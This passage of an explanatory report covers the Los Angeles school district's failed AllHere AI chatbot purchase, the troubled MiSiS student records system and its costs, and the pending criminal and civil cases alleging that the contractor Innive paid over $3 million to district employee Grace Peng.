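Several specialists thought the district had tried to make one product do too much. Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, which funds technology projects, told Education Week that this is what happens "when you let the technology lead you." A district should first decide what problem it has, and then whether AI is the best way to fix it. Experts whom Peetz Stephens and colleagues interviewed in 2026 also thought education tools work best on narrow problems. A chatbot that only answered questions about bus schedules and grades would have been much easier to build and test.

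Rick Gay, who manages purchasing for a Texas school district, recommended asking a vendor for a similar product it has already built and for references from districts that use it. AllHere would have struggled to provide either. Its website claimed that it had worked with more than 8,000 schools, but prosecutors say it never had more than 31 customers. Each customer would have needed about 260 schools on average, and only very large districts have that many. Calling references might have raised doubts that a financial check would not, since AllHere's investors allegedly received false accounts.

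*Time* ranked AllHere among the world's top education technology companies two months before it collapsed. One of its investors wrote that his firm had helped Smith-Griffin get onto a *Forbes* list. Bree Dusseault of the Center for Reinventing Public Education, a research group, thought that AllHere making such lists showed how hard it was to tell which vendors were good.

Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said a larger company would have charged more but carried less risk. He also thought the district moved too fast. The district took 13 months to go from asking for bids to launching Ed. Goel's own chatbot for adult students, Jill Watson, had been in development for about eight years and had reached 60 or 70 of his university's roughly 3,000 classes. Few school districts could wait that long, but Los Angeles could have run Ed for a year with its 1,000 test students before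 adding 55,000 more.

Punya Mishra of Arizona State University wanted contracts to state who owns student data, where the vendor keeps it and what penalty the vendor pays for misusing it. The Los Angeles contract did have data rules, but the vendor had $18,000 in the bank, so a penalty would have been hard to collect. Whiteley more practically suggested that the district should have audited how its vendors handled personal information. An auditor could have seen the problem before the launch by typing "Hello" into Ed.

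## What is alleged about payments in the student records contracts?

Los Angeles County prosecutors allege that a company working on the district's student records system paid more than $3 million to a district employee who helped it win contracts. The employee, Hong "Grace" Peng, and the company's owner, Gautham Sampath, have both pleaded not guilty. The case concerns software for keeping school records, not classroom devices or AI.

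### The system and the lawsuit behind it

My Integrated Student Information System, or MiSiS, holds each student's enrollment, attendance, grades, class schedule, transcript and special education records. Counselors use it to put students into classes, and teachers use it to take attendance.

The district built its student records system because of a lawsuit. In 1993 the American Civil Liberties Union sued in the name of Chanda Smith, a student whose records weren't transferred when she changed schools, so nobody tested her for special education services. The district agreed in a settlement to modernize its data systems, according to KPCC's *Costs for building LA Unified's data system may top $200 million*. It had 26 at the time, and they didn't share information.

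The first attempt was ISIS, which the company Maximus began building in 2003. The district spent $112 million on the system and never used most of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's student information system becomes a technological disaster* (2014). In a 2011 test, ISIS completed 82% of the tasks, while software from the Fresno schools completed 20%. But in late 2012 the district dropped ISIS and decided to build MiSiS from the Fresno code. Ron Chandler, then the district's head of technology, said the Fresno software had improved since the test and would be cheaper to maintain.

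The district also sued the companies behind ISIS, but arbitrators found that the companies had delivered the software as required and that the district had caused some of its own problems. The district paid one of the companies $3.75 million and spent another $2.3 million on outside lawyers.

### The failed launch in 2014

MiSiS went live for the first day of school, 12 August 2014, and quickly overloaded the district's servers. Many teachers couldn't enter grades or attendance, or see which students were in their classes. John Deasy, the superintendent, acknowledged that the software needed more than 600 fixes or enhancements.

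Jefferson High School in South Los Angeles had some of the worst problems. Hundreds of students waited in the auditorium during periods with no class, according to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Temporary Restraining Order* (2014). Others got courses they had already passed, or periods labeled "Home" or "Service" with no teaching. One student was still in four classes she had passed as a sophomore. About eight weeks into the school year, the judge ordered state education officials to intervene. The school board then approved $1.1 million to fix the schedules, according to LA School Report's *Cruz. vs. California* page.

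The court attributed the failures at Jefferson "in part" to the MiSiS software. Its order also mentions a student who had started trigonometry ten weeks late the previous year, before MiSiS was running. Clough (2014) reported in *Teachers, loss of grants, personnel shifts — and MiSiS — played roles in mess* that officials also blamed lost grants, staff changes and teachers who refused to alter schedules. The trigonometry case suggests they were right that the software wasn't the only cause, though they had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

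The district's inspector general called the management of the MiSiS project "grossly inadequate." The district had launched the software before it finished testing the whole system or fixed errors in the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Management of LAUSD student records system found ‘grossly inadequate’* (2014). Government Technology's *An Inside Look at the MiSiS Crisis and Recovery in LA Unified* reports that principals, teachers and a board member had warned that MiSiS wasn't ready, and that people on the project team were afraid to speak up. In October 2014, Chandler lost his job over the failed launch, the same week that Deasy left under pressure over MiSiS and the iPads.

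### What the records system cost

The district budgeted $29.7 million for MiSiS in 2013. KPCC reported that the cost would pass $173.8 million by June 2017, nearly six times the budget, and that officials thought it could exceed $203 million by 2018. Neither figure appears to include the $112 million for ISIS. Adding that to the $203 million would bring the district's spending on student records software to about $315 million over 15 years.

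Most of an earlier figure of "more than $130 million," from October 2014, was money spent on ISIS, so it is a poor guide to the eventual cost of MiSiS. As it had for the iPads, the district turned to school construction bonds, asking for $79.6 million to repair the system, LAist reported.

The repairs worked. Diane Pappas, a district lawyer who took over the project, said students had proper schedules when schools opened in August 2015. By about 2017 the team had fixed 5,700 bugs, and 40,000 people were logging in each day. But the work took about 250 district employees and Microsoft contractors, and the district still needed outside help after Microsoft left.

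Innive, a Texas technology company, began working for the district in 2017. The contracts in the criminal case date from 2018 to 2022, so the alleged payments can't explain the failed launch or most of the overspending before 2018.

### The charges against Peng and Sampath

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, publicized the criminal case on 26 March 2026. His office alleges that Peng, a technical project manager, helped steer more than $22 million in contracts to Innive, mainly for work on MiSiS, and that Sampath then sent her more than $3 million through other companies.

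- Peng faces one felony count of money laundering and one of having a financial interest in a contract made in an official capacity.
- Sampath faces the same two counts and a third, of aiding and abetting a public official to have such an interest.

Each could get up to seven years in county jail, according to Government Technology's *IT Employee Steals $22M From LAUSD in Money-Laundering Scheme*.

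Money laundering means moving the proceeds of a crime in ways that hide where they came from. The other charge involves a California law that bars public employees from helping to make a government contract if they stand to gain from it personally. Suppose a principal helps choose a painter for the school, and the painter has agreed to give the principal a share of the fee. The principal has a financial interest in the contract, even if the price is fair and the work is excellent.

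Prosecutors have to show that Peng had a stake in contracts she helped to make, but they don't have to show that Innive did bad work.

### How the alleged scheme worked

The most detailed account is in a civil lawsuit the district filed in April 2026 against Peng, Sampath and Innive. *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* (Blume, 2026) describes the lawsuit's allegations. The district wants its money back, so its complaint presents the evidence as unfavorably to the defendants as it can.

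According to the lawsuit, Peng and Sampath had known each other since at least 2015. In mid-February 2018, Peng scored competing bids and gave Innive the higher score, which led to a contract. A month later, she asked Sampath whether to send him bank details for DDManta, a company the district says she owned or controlled. Sampath and Innive allegedly used six other companies to pass money to DDManta.

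According to the lawsuit, Peng helped increase the value of Innive's contracts after they were awarded. She allegedly signed a change order in May 2019 that raised Innive's payments by $270,344, and separate work orders that year for $550,000 and $1,326,000. One later change order was for nearly $3 million. A change order adds work or money to an existing contract, usually without letting other companies bid, so careful scoring of the original bids would have given only partial protection.

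The district alleges that in July 2020 Peng scored bids for a new agreement and again gave Innive her highest score. It also says she signed certifications that she had no financial connection to anyone at the company. If so, the district asked about financial connections but relied on the employee to answer honestly.

The criminal complaint relies heavily on text messages. In one, Peng allegedly told Sampath, "I broke all law for you already lol." In others, they allegedly discussed using several companies because the money would otherwise be easy to trace, and Sampath allegedly told Peng to delete their chats. The messages look very bad for both, but the public has seen only those that prosecutors and the district chose to quote.

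### Why $22 million is not the size of the alleged payoff

Some reports have conflated the two main figures. Government Technology's headline says an employee "steals $22M," though its article gives the figures correctly. Fox LA's *Former LAUSD employee charged in $22M corruption scheme* says the scheme "diverted over $22 million in school funds."

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| About $39 million | All of Innive's contracts with the district |
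| More than $22 million | The contracts that prosecutors and the district say were illegal |
| More than $3 million | The money that Peng allegedly received |

If the allegations are true, about one dollar in seven from the disputed contracts went back to Peng. Neither defendant is charged with stealing $22 million. Innive did work in return for that money, and MiSiS is still in use.

It is harder to say how much the district lost, because the reports give no estimate of what the same services should have cost. Innive may have charged more to cover the payments, or a better company may have lost the work. Peng allegedly suggested in a text that they could give Innive more work and then charge for more hours, which would mean the district paid for work it didn't need.

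### What the defense says

Michael Kraut, Sampath's lawyer, said that Innive had produced exactly what its contracts required, that Sampath didn't know how the district had awarded the contract, and that prosecutors had "jumped the gun." He said the $3 million came from other "long-term contractual issues" with Peng and had nothing to do with the district, according to LAist's *District attorney files felony charges against former LAUSD employee*. Peng declined to comment to LAist, and her lawyer declined to comment on the civil suit. Innive did not respond to Blume.

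Kraut's first point is a good answer to the headlines about theft but a weaker one to the actual charges, which don't depend on the quality of the work.

As LAist reported it, he disputed what the $3 million was for, not whether Sampath paid it. If the money was for a separate business deal, that could help Sampath against the claim that he was rewarding Peng for contracts. It could also hurt Peng, because an employee who takes money from a contractor for any reason may have a financial interest in that contractor's work.

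The quoted messages are hard to reconcile with the claim that Sampath didn't know how the district chose Innive. Prosecutors say that in June 2018 Peng told him he was lucky because she was on the selection committee.

### How the district found out

The district learned at a conference in April 2022 that Peng was working for Sampath, when a former district employee who had gone to work for Innive told Richard Alvarez, a member of the district's technology staff. Alvarez told his supervisor, who alerted the inspector general.

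LAUSD's *Statement Regarding Felony Charges Against Former Los Angeles Unified Employee* (2026) says that the referral came "as soon as" a supervisor learned of a possible conflict of interest, and that the inspector general then notified the district attorney. Investigators served search warrants at Peng's home and workplace, and Peng resigned in October 2022. Prosecutors filed charges more than three years later.

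The supervisor seems to have acted properly and quickly. But by April 2022 the alleged scheme had been running for about four years, and the warning came from someone who had left the district to work for the vendor, not from an audit. There may have been an earlier chance to stop it, because Peng allegedly wrote in one text that a district employee had "apprehensions" about how much money was going to Sampath. It is unclear whether that employee told anyone else.

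### The district's lawsuit and where both cases stand

The district appears to want the full $22 million back, and possibly punitive damages as well. The district argues in its complaint that a public body can recover what it paid under an illegal contract "without restoring the benefits it received," which would let it keep the work Innive did on MiSiS. That sounds harsh on the company, but a contractor that risked only the $3 million would have much less reason to obey the law.

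The district previously sued the builders of ISIS over this records system and lost. That case was largely about whether the software worked. Bank records and text messages should make the current case easier to prove, because it is about who profited from the contracts. The district also needs less proof than the prosecutors do, because a civil court only has to find the district's account more likely than not.

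Collecting the money could be the harder part. In May it was unclear whether Sampath still had a role at Innive, and the reports don't cover how much any of the defendants can pay.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a trial, verdict or changed plea in the criminal case, or of a ruling or settlement in the civil suit. Both cases are most likely still pending, and the allegations remain unproven.

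### The closest match to "payoffs by vendors"

Prosecutors allege that a vendor paid off a district employee who scored its bids and approved its work. Neither the iPad purchase nor, so far, the AllHere inquiry has led to such a charge. Blume reports that the AllHere inquiry has no connection to this case.

The reported charges don't include bribery. Prosecutors may have preferred the conflict-of-interest charge because it doesn't require them to prove that Sampath paid for a particular decision.

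Ravitch's phrase also refers to "vendors", while this case involves one vendor and one project manager. The published allegations do not suggest that Peng helped choose laptops, learning apps or AI tools, and the district would need a records system even if students did all their work on paper.
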